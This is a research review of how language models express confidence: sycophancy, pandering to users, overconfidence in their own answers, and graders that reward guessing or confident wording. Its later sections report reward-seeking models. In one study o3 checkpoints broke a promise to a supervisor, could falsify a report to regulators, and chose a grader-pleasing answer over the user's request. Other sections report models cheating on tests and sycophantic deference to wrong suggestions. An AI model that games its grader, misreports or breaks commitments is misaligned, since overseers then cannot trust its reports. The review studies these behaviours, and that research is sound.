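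On the conversations, Qwen2 72B was right 55% of the time without a suggestion. With wrong suggestions, its accuracy fell to 34% if the user gave no confidence, 35% if the user was 80% sure, and 38% if the user was 20% sure. Expressing doubt therefore helped a little, but a wrong suggestion from a very unsure user still lowered accuracy by 17 points. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62% to between 13% and 17% across the same three kinds of wrong suggestion.

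These were yes-or-no questions, so someone who is only 20% sure of "yes" should think "no" is more likely. A model that took the number literally would have moved away from the suggestion. In conversation, though, "about 20% sure" may mean "I'm guessing", in which case the model should mostly ignore the suggestion.

Sicilia and colleagues also tested how well a model's confidence predicted whether its answer was right. They measured confidence by the model's own rating from 1 to 10 or by the token probability of its answer, and converted these measures into probabilities by fitting a curve to a sample of answers. For the ratings, the Brier score on the conversations improved from 0.274 to 0.198 when users always made wrong suggestions.

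Bad advice improved the models' Brier scores because it made their mistakes more predictable. If a model is right half of the time, someone who always gives its answers a 50% chance of being right gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the model nearly always copies a wrong suggestion and is right only 17% of the time, someone who always says 17% gets a better score, about 0.14. Most of the improvement disappeared when users were right half of the time. Brier scores do not show whether the models stated more or less confidence on average.

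Sicilia and colleagues then fitted the curve with information about whether the user had made a suggestion and how sure the user was. This made the predictions more accurate when users' confidence was well calibrated, but the results were mixed when it was not. A system could therefore correct for some of the user's influence without changing the model.

The models' explanations did little to reveal that influence. In a small sample, only 1.5% of Qwen2's explanations mentioned the user's suggestion. Human readers rated explanations written after a wrong suggestion about as persuasive as the others.

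### Support expressed in ordinary prose

Most users judge a model's certainty from its wording and never ask for a probability. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far that wording follows the user's apparent belief. For each of 349 claims, they wrote 32 prompts ranging from sceptical to convinced, and gave them to 18 models. Two other language models then estimated, for each prompt and response, what odds its writer would consider fair for a bet on the claim.

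The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, with both in log-odds. At a score of 20, the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. For example, if the user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, a model that would say 50% to a neutral user moves from about 43% to 57%.

| Model | Score when the user discusses the claim | Score when the user assigns a task |
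|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. For example, when one user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health figure, Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it in the sign. Someone who writes talking points for a debate does not necessarily believe them, so Botas and colleagues tried to include only tasks where the user needed the truth.

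They also chose claims on which users were unlikely to know more than the model and removed prompts that contained new evidence. These choices make it harder to defend the shifts as reasonable updates. But the score measures only what the text conveys, so it cannot show whether a model's token probabilities also changed. The score also depends on which models judge the text, although the rankings were fairly stable.

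### Users who describe themselves

How users describe themselves can affect a model's answer even if they express no opinion. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models about quitting smoking on behalf of 12 imaginary users, who were aged 16 to 68 and ranged from novices to experts.

All six models told novices to consult a doctor or another authority more often than they told experts to. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of those to experts. Five of the six models also gave experts fewer basic facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered an average of 4.2 of seven types of fact for novices and 2.7 for experts.

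A model might be equally confident with a novice and a lung specialist but tell only the novice to "talk to your doctor" because it assumes the specialist does not need the advice. Similarly, leaving out facts that an expert already knows does not show confidence. Yousefi and colleagues counted hedging phrases but did not report the counts for each type of user. The users also differed in several ways at once. The 40-year-old novice was an office manager who smoked a pack a day, while the expert of the same age was a lung specialist who smoked in secret.

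In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions whose correct answers do not depend on the user, and varied how the user's authority, reading level or willingness to believe claims was described. For example, the user asking about a German scientist's education could be a high school student, a graduate student or a medical historian. The study found that such descriptions can make factual answers less reliable.

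Akpinar and colleagues scored correctness, complexity of language and acknowledgement of uncertainty separately, which helps avoid mistaking a change of style for a change of confidence. However, the language model that scored complexity and acknowledgement of uncertainty also saw the description of the user. It might have scored the same caveat differently when the user was described as a historian. Hiding the description from the scoring model would remove this problem.

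### Telling a change in confidence from a change in wording

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how sure a model's reasoning sounds with three estimates of its underlying confidence. The first uses token probabilities. The second combines these with the model's internal activity, so that doubt about an early step carries over to later ones. For the third, they restarted the reasoning at various points, ten times each, and counted how often the model continued in the same way. They did not vary the user, but their method could help show whether a user changes the model's underlying confidence or only how sure its reasoning sounds.

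They found a clear case in which wording changed without a matching change in confidence. The table compares two models with versions trained further on long written reasoning. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the questions are graduate-level and cover many subjects.

| Model | How sure the wording sounds | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence including internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
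| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning-trained | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The reasoning-trained models wrote much more hesitantly, questioning and correcting themselves more often. But Llama's underlying confidence rose slightly on both measures, while Qwen's fell on one and rose on the other. Someone who counted hedges would have concluded that both models had become much less sure.

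The same comparison would work for two descriptions of a user. Suppose a model's wording scores 0.8 for certainty when the user is described as a patient, and 0.5 when the user is described as a cardiologist asking the same question. If all three confidence estimates stay the same, the description probably changed only the wording. If they all fall too, it probably also changed the model's underlying confidence.

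To see how the user affects a model, researchers would need to look at wording and confidence separately. Gani and colleagues combine them into a faithfulness score, which is 1 minus the gap between them. If a model drops from 0.8 on both to 0.5 on both, its score is perfect each time, so the score alone would not show the change.

Changes in the estimates are also safer to compare than their absolute levels. On very difficult questions from many fields, the model QwQ-32B answered only 11% correctly, but the three estimates of its confidence were 0.61, 0.82 and 0.70. Gani and colleagues also rescaled the token-probability estimate to fit between 0 and 1, so it is not a true probability.

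None of these estimates is fully private, because the user's description can change the token probabilities and a restarted chain of reasoning may already contain a remark about what a cardiologist would think. Researchers could reduce the second problem by sampling complete answers from the beginning for each user. They would also have to track the probability of the same option, since a model could be 80% sure of one answer and then 80% sure of a different one.

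Researchers can ask people for another rating after the audience has left. This is less useful with a language model, because the user's remarks don't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without them would normally give the original answer again. It is more useful to compare conversations that differ only in what the user says, measuring both the wording and the estimates of confidence in each.

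## Language models asked for confidence before and after committing to an answer

When a user asks a language model how sure it is of an answer it has just given, the conversation already attributes that answer to the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested how much this attribution affects confidence by presenting the same answers sometimes as the model's and sometimes as the user's.

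### One answer in two places

A chatbot receives a conversation as a single text formatted with a chat template, which marks where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. In one version, the answer was in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. In the other, the user provided both the question and the answer in one message and asked about "the answer".

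They tested six models with downloadable weights, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured confidence by the probability of the token "true" when they asked whether the answer was correct, by a percentage, and by a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers. The table gives averages for the six models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. All figures are percentage points.

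| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence when the answer is in the assistant's turn | Calibration error, assistant's turn | Calibration error, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 50.1 | 24.0 |

According to the abstract, models give "up to 26% higher confidence" to their own responses. This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase, and it is an average across models for the measure with the largest gap. For individual models, the gap on these questions ranged from 1.5 to 46 points. The abstract's 26% figure for the improvement in calibration is also in percentage points. In relative terms, the calibration error for phrases fell by about half.

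The gap was usually smaller on the other two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), where it averaged between 8 and 20 points depending on the measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested only on MMLU, showed gaps of 8 to 22 points.

The chat template itself worsens calibration only slightly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model with its base version, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. When they measured confidence by the token probabilities of the four options, assistant training added 13.1 points to the calibration error, and the template added another 2.7.

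### Answers the model never chose

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, and called it the model's own answer, although the model had not chosen it. Three quarters of these "own" answers were therefore wrong, and the model might never have picked them. The experiment also changed the question's wording along with the answer's position. Asking about "the answer" in both versions would show whether the word "your" contributes to the gap.

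Some extra confidence might be reasonable. With the template, these models picked the right option 58% to 83% of the time, so an answer that a model really has chosen is much more likely to be right than one picked at random. The conversation told the model, falsely, that it had chosen each of the four. But a model can work through the question again with the same knowledge, so its earlier answer should give it little new information.

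Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, which they say should have made models more confident in the user's answers. But the user in their prompt never claims to believe the answer, so the result is compatible with models yielding to users who do state an opinion.

### Moving the answer to the user's turn

To correct the model's stated confidence, the researchers propose letting it answer, copying its answer into a user message, and only then asking how confident it is. This requires no retraining, and it improved average calibration on every measure.

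It may work less well in ordinary use, because the models' confidence was so inflated on this test that almost anything that lowered it would have helped. Exactly one of the four options was right, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%, but it added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's, depending on the measure.

A user normally asks only about the answer the model chose. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting 18 points would leave them at 70%, making them 9 points underconfident instead of 9 points overconfident. The correction is more useful if it lowers confidence mainly in wrong answers. There is some evidence that it does, since the gap between turns was most pronounced for wrong answers that models rated near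 zero in the user's turn and as high as 60% in the assistant's.

Someone who knew nothing and gave every option 25% would get a Brier score of 0.188, where lower is better. With the answer in the user's turn, the models averaged 0.208 for the probability of "true", 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases did better than this baseline, and only slightly. The two Qwen3 models did far better with phrases, scoring about 0.06, which they could not have achieved without telling right answers from wrong ones.

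### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a model's own answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities and calculated its confidence from adjusted token probabilities.

In a second turn, the model received advice from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. Kumaran and colleagues either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx", and then asked for a final answer. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer, whereas a model's only record of it is the text.

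Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 39% of visible answers and 85% of hidden ones. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer and was 21 points more confident in it than it should have been. When the advice was blank and the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

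Three further experiments narrow down the cause:

- Gemma was not just copying. When the question was which of two numbers was even and the researchers inserted the wrong answer as its own, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible.
- The effect did not arise because text in the conversation outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. It was about as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.
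- The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed it 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when it was hidden.

The last result is the best evidence that ownership matters, because the answer was visible either way and only its supposed source changed.

### Sticking to an answer and overreacting to criticism

Gemma tended to keep its first answer when it could see it, but it also gave opposing advice too much weight. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Advice that agreed with the first answer had only about 1.1 times the justified effect.

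With two options, a model should give up its answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. Advice from an adviser who is right half of the time is useless and should never change the model's answer. The table compares this rule with the confidence at which Gemma abandoned a hidden answer half of the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence at which Gemma switched half of the time |
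|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

A rough calculation shows how the same model can be both stubborn and too easily swayed. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its first answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall 17 points, to 63%. If the first answer is hidden, its confidence falls 2.6 times as far, to about 36%, and the model switches. If the answer is visible, the disagreement lowers its confidence by about twice what Bayes' rule implies, which would leave it at 46%, but seeing its own answer adds back about 21 points. The model ends at 67% and keeps its answer.

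In this example, the two errors nearly cancel out, and something similar happened on average. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma ended up 9 points overconfident if its answer was visible and 30 points underconfident if it was hidden. Moving a model's answer to the user's turn may therefore remove a boost that was offsetting an overreaction to criticism, although neither study tested this.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept an answer more often when it was visible than when it was hidden. All these models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

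### Giving reasons before the answer

Gemma committed to an answer by writing a single letter. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, which gives them much more text to be consistent with. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models were more confident when they reasoned before answering, and that the increase was larger when the answer was wrong.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found a likely explanation in models that answer questions about images: the model has usually already stated the answer in its reasoning, which inflates the answer's token probability.

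To test this, they blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They then scored how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For one model and 3,900 questions, the results were:

| What came before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
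| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens blanked out | 0.21 |

Reasoning did not systematically raise two other measures of confidence: the model's reply when asked whether its answer was correct, and how often ten separate runs agreed. Welch and colleagues therefore recommend using agreement between runs to measure confidence in models that reason. Their result is further evidence that token probability after reasoning is a poor measure of private confidence.

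Reasoning can make the confidence that models state better calibrated. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. They attribute this to habits such as trying alternatives and backtracking. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to do the same. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned briefly were highly confident even though they missed many of the solutions, and more reflection reduced this overconfidence.

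The kind of reasoning therefore seems to matter more than whether a model reasons at all. A model that looks for ways its first idea could be wrong may end up better calibrated, much like people who criticise their own views before taking a position, but a model that only elaborates on its first idea may not. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this second pattern "lock-in", but their evidence for it is weak. They compared different amounts of reasoning in only one small model, on 47 trick questions. They also report average overconfidence above 25 points at every reasoning length, but a calibration error of only 1.5 points at the longest. These figures cannot both be right, because calibration error can never be smaller than average overconfidence.

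*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to prevent lock-in. GPT-3 had to list relevant facts and their sources, then reason about them, before answering. This cut its calibration error from 30.3 to 22.8 points, while several other reasoning prompts made its overconfidence worse. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but collecting evidence before drawing a conclusion is still worth testing.

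### Explaining a mistake afterwards

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three students' handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" with a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and most of the models often attributed it to an adult. Lee asked the models to explain their judgments after they had learned the correct matches.

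DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114, and in the ones Lee read, it was describing its own reasoning. Yet without extra context, it had matched only 23% of the answers correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with 67% confidence, and mentioned stereotyping in only 18 of 96 explanations.

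A model can thus describe a mistake fluently and still be very prone to making it. Explaining the mistake might help correct it, but the experiment could not test this, because each of DeepSeek's conversations ended after the explanation and nothing carried over to the next. Lee suggests showing the model the texts again in a new order within the same conversation. New texts would be a better test, because the model would already know the answers to these three.

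One version of the experiment included what Lee calls an audience-awareness instruction, which told the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, such as a student writing for a teacher. This hint about the texts raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol from 63% to 84% but did not detectably help the three weakest models. The instruction did not test accountability, because it gave the models no audience of their own.

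### Defending a position in a debate

In a test closer to Tetlock's experiments, researchers would tell a model that it must justify its answer to a reviewer whose views it does not know. They would give this warning before the question in some runs and only after the model had answered in others. No such experiment turned up among preprints posted since June 2025, though one may exist elsewhere. It would be easy to run, and it could isolate the effect of timing more cleanly than a study of people, because researchers could add the late warning to a copy of the same conversation. They would also need control runs in which they told the model to check its answer carefully but did not mention a reviewer.

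The nearest evidence comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue for or against six policies over three rounds. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. Across 60 debates between different models, the average estimate rose from 72.9% in the first round to 83.3% in the last, although the two sides' estimates should average 50%. Even when models knew they faced a copy of themselves and had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their estimates rose from 50% to 57%.

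The timing of the question may have contributed to the rise in confidence. Each model gave its estimate after writing its latest speech but before reading its opponent's reply, so it had read one more speech for its own side than for the other. Asking again after the reply would show how much of the rise remains. No comparison group wrote the same arguments without an opponent or a judge, so the debates cannot isolate the audience's effect.

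### Bolstering without a motive

These results closely resemble defensive bolstering but differ from it in two ways. Witnesses whom a prosecutor had briefed became surer of mistaken identifications, and a model's confidence in an answer rises once the answer is attributed to it. But bolstering means collecting reasons for a position, and Gemma wrote only the letter of its answer. There was also no audience to whom the answer had to be justified. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, commitment simplified people's thinking only when they expected to explain themselves to someone.

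Explanations of bolstering in people usually involve a motive, such as wanting to avoid looking weak. Kumaran and colleagues likewise write of a "drive for self-consistency" in language models. They found that a model treats an answer differently when the text attributes it to the model. A wish to be consistent could produce this pattern, but so could a habit learned from text, where people usually stand by an answer they have just given.

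*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes a mechanism that involves no such wish. It identifies a small set of internal components that raise a model's stated confidence once the model has committed to an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is right. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of a motive, although the model could still have something one might call a motive, since human motives also depend on mechanisms in the brain.

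A motive to look consistent or capable should have more effect when someone is watching. In debates between copies of the same model, Prasad and Nguyen varied whether each side's confidence estimates were shown to its opponent. The average first estimate was 63.5% when the opponent would see it and 64.1% when it was private, and both rose by about 11 points over the debate. A model might respond differently to a judge who, unlike an opponent, can penalise it for being wrong.

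## Training and grading as the language model's audience

In reinforcement learning, a language model's audience is a grader that scores its answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer or another model. If graders give higher scores to answers that sound sure, training will push the model towards sounding sure, even though it has no reputation to protect.

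Training could affect how certain a language model sounds in two ways. It could give the model a habit of confident wording that it uses with every reader. Or the model could learn to infer what a grader wants and adjust how certain it sounds to match. The second is closer to what people do when they expect an audience.

Models first learn to predict text, and this stage rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. If half of the texts that begin the same way continue with "yes", the model gets the best average score by giving "yes" a 50% chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which show that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

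### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models encourage guessing, as many school exams do. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it this many points on average:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Because "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being correct. A model that is 5% sure of someone's birthday should still name a date. This grading is a pure form of outcome accountability, because only the correctness of the answer counts.

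Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives to a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The test's designers choose a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering now earns, on average:

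*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*, so the model should answer only in that case. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know".

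| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Awarding *t* points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If declining earns three quarters of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

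Public tests can plausibly influence a model even if it never trains on them, because developers use the scores to choose between training methods and model versions. Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training copies of a model under different scoring rules.

### Telling models about the penalty

In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtracting published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

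| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four scores.

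The models also changed their behaviour when the prompt described how they would be graded. Without the safeguard, and with wrong answers losing 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt left out the scoring and 0.18 when it included an equivalent rule. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and the other two models improved less.

They did not adjust enough, though. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models averaged below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. But the scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or had doubts and answered anyway out of habit.

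Penalties like these affect whether a model answers, but not how much certainty the answer expresses. Most graders will give the answer "possibly 30 September" the full point if the date is right, so while rewarding guesses can explain why a model names a date, it doesn't explain why the model leaves out "possibly".

### Graders that prefer confident wording

A program cannot easily check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so developers often ask people to choose the better of two responses and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model can then score far more responses than people could.

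Early evidence suggested that both people and reward models favour confident wording. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models scored the same response higher when it came with a higher confidence figure. Hosking and colleagues found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, so a preference for confident wording can help errors pass unnoticed.

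Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same preference in five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. They compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They think a good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

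Among wrong answers, all five models preferred unhedged ones to hedged ones. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged.

To see why the order matters, suppose that two graders give these scores, which are only illustrative:

| Response | Good grader | Biased grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 10 | 10 |
| Right, hedged | 8 | 6 |
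| Wrong, hedged | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 3 |

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, the good grader gives it an average of 10*p* points for a plain answer and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) for a hedged one. The plain answer scores higher on average only if *p* is above 60%. The biased grader gives the plain answer a higher score whether it is right or wrong, so the model maximizes its score by never hedging.

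Fein and colleagues partly corrected the bias without retraining the reward models. They compared a reward model's internal activity for hedged and plain answers, found the average difference, and removed that component before the model gave its score. After this change, reward models tended to prefer plain answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged answers when they could not.

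The same technique worked less reliably on stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with its ability to pick the right answer. Removing the bias raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one that had been best calibrated. In that model, the preference for high confidence apparently overlapped with useful information about which answers were right. A weaker correction left its correlation almost unchanged.

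Reward models may also contribute to sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, five reward models preferred a response that agreed with that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they ranked the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing.

The study did not examine how much of these biases a language model picks up in training. The five reward models are also publicly available, and the leading companies may use others with different faults.

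### Training with a simulated listener

Developers can also use a listener's reaction to encourage honest wording. LACIE, a method that Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced in 2024, trains a model on the reactions of a second model that plays a listener. The listener accepts or rejects each answer depending on how convincing it sounds, and the training favours responses that lead it to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. After training, the models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong. People accepted roughly half as many of their wrong answers as before, and about as many of their right ones.

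Rewarding acceptance alone would have taught the models to persuade. People accepted fewer wrong answers after LACIE training, which suggests that it taught the models something more useful. But training with a listener who can only accept or reject an answer does little to encourage a model to express degrees of confidence.

Suppose for simplicity that a model earns 1 point when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. A model that is 55% sure of its answer expects 0.55 points if the listener accepts it and 0.45 if the listener rejects it, so it should sound as convincing as it can. A model that is 95% sure should do the same. The wording would help a reader tell whether the model thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong, but not whether it is 55% or 95% sure.

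Listeners with different standards could solve this problem if the penalties differed too. Suppose the model states a percentage, and each listener accepts the answer only if that percentage exceeds their threshold *t*. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points if it is wrong, as in the rule from Kalai and colleagues. A model that is 70% sure would gain points on average when listeners with thresholds below 70% accept its answer and lose points when those with higher thresholds do, so its best choice is to say exactly 70%. The payment method in the Munich experiment on intelligence tests encouraged honest reports in much the same way.

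Even then, a model might learn phrases that work on a simulated listener but mislead people. To check, researchers could show the model's wrong answers to new human readers and see whether they accept more of them than before the training.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model could favour confident wording out of habit, without representing a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four versions of OpenAI's o3 adapt to what they believe their grader rewards. The versions were saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of them is the o3 that OpenAI released.

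Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been a poor test, because a model might disbelieve them or suspect it was being tested. It might also take them as instructions, as the models may have done when Kalai and colleagues told them about the penalties.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents that presented a false claim as fact. For example, one copy of a model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the opposite. The documents described only what graders and users wanted, not how models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

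The documents had to set the grader against someone else. A model that learns only that graders like compact lists may infer that users like them too, and write them to help users. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. They therefore measured this difference:

grader gap = share of compact lists when graders want them and users want loops − share when users want them and graders want loops

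If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

Across 14 programming tests and three choices of coding style, the later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than the earliest one did, whether the grader's opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those opponents against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

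In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
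|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it learned that the grader rewards completing the task. The large difference therefore arose mainly because this version became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, had similar results.

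In some of its written reasoning, the late version chooses to satisfy the grader over the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should choose an even number and answers "4". Højmark and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common this reasoning is.

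To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an openly available model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right audience, but on three of four tests, the copy trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They also examined two models that the research group Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. For one coding style, this training had raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

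This is fairly strong evidence that at least some models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases this tendency is weaker, because it comes mainly from one training run and short programming tasks. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues found that this did not explain the increase.

### A version that measures confidence

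Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, such as coding style and broken promises, but not the models' confidence in their answers or the confidence they expressed. To study confidence, researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward bold answers while users want honest doubt, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then answer the same factual questions and state a probability for each answer.

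Researchers would also need to record each copy's accuracy and how often it repeats an answer, as in experiments that vary the user, because a belief about the grader might change how the model works through the questions as well as what it states. Repeating the test on versions from earlier in training would show whether reinforcement learning makes stated confidence more sensitive to the grader.

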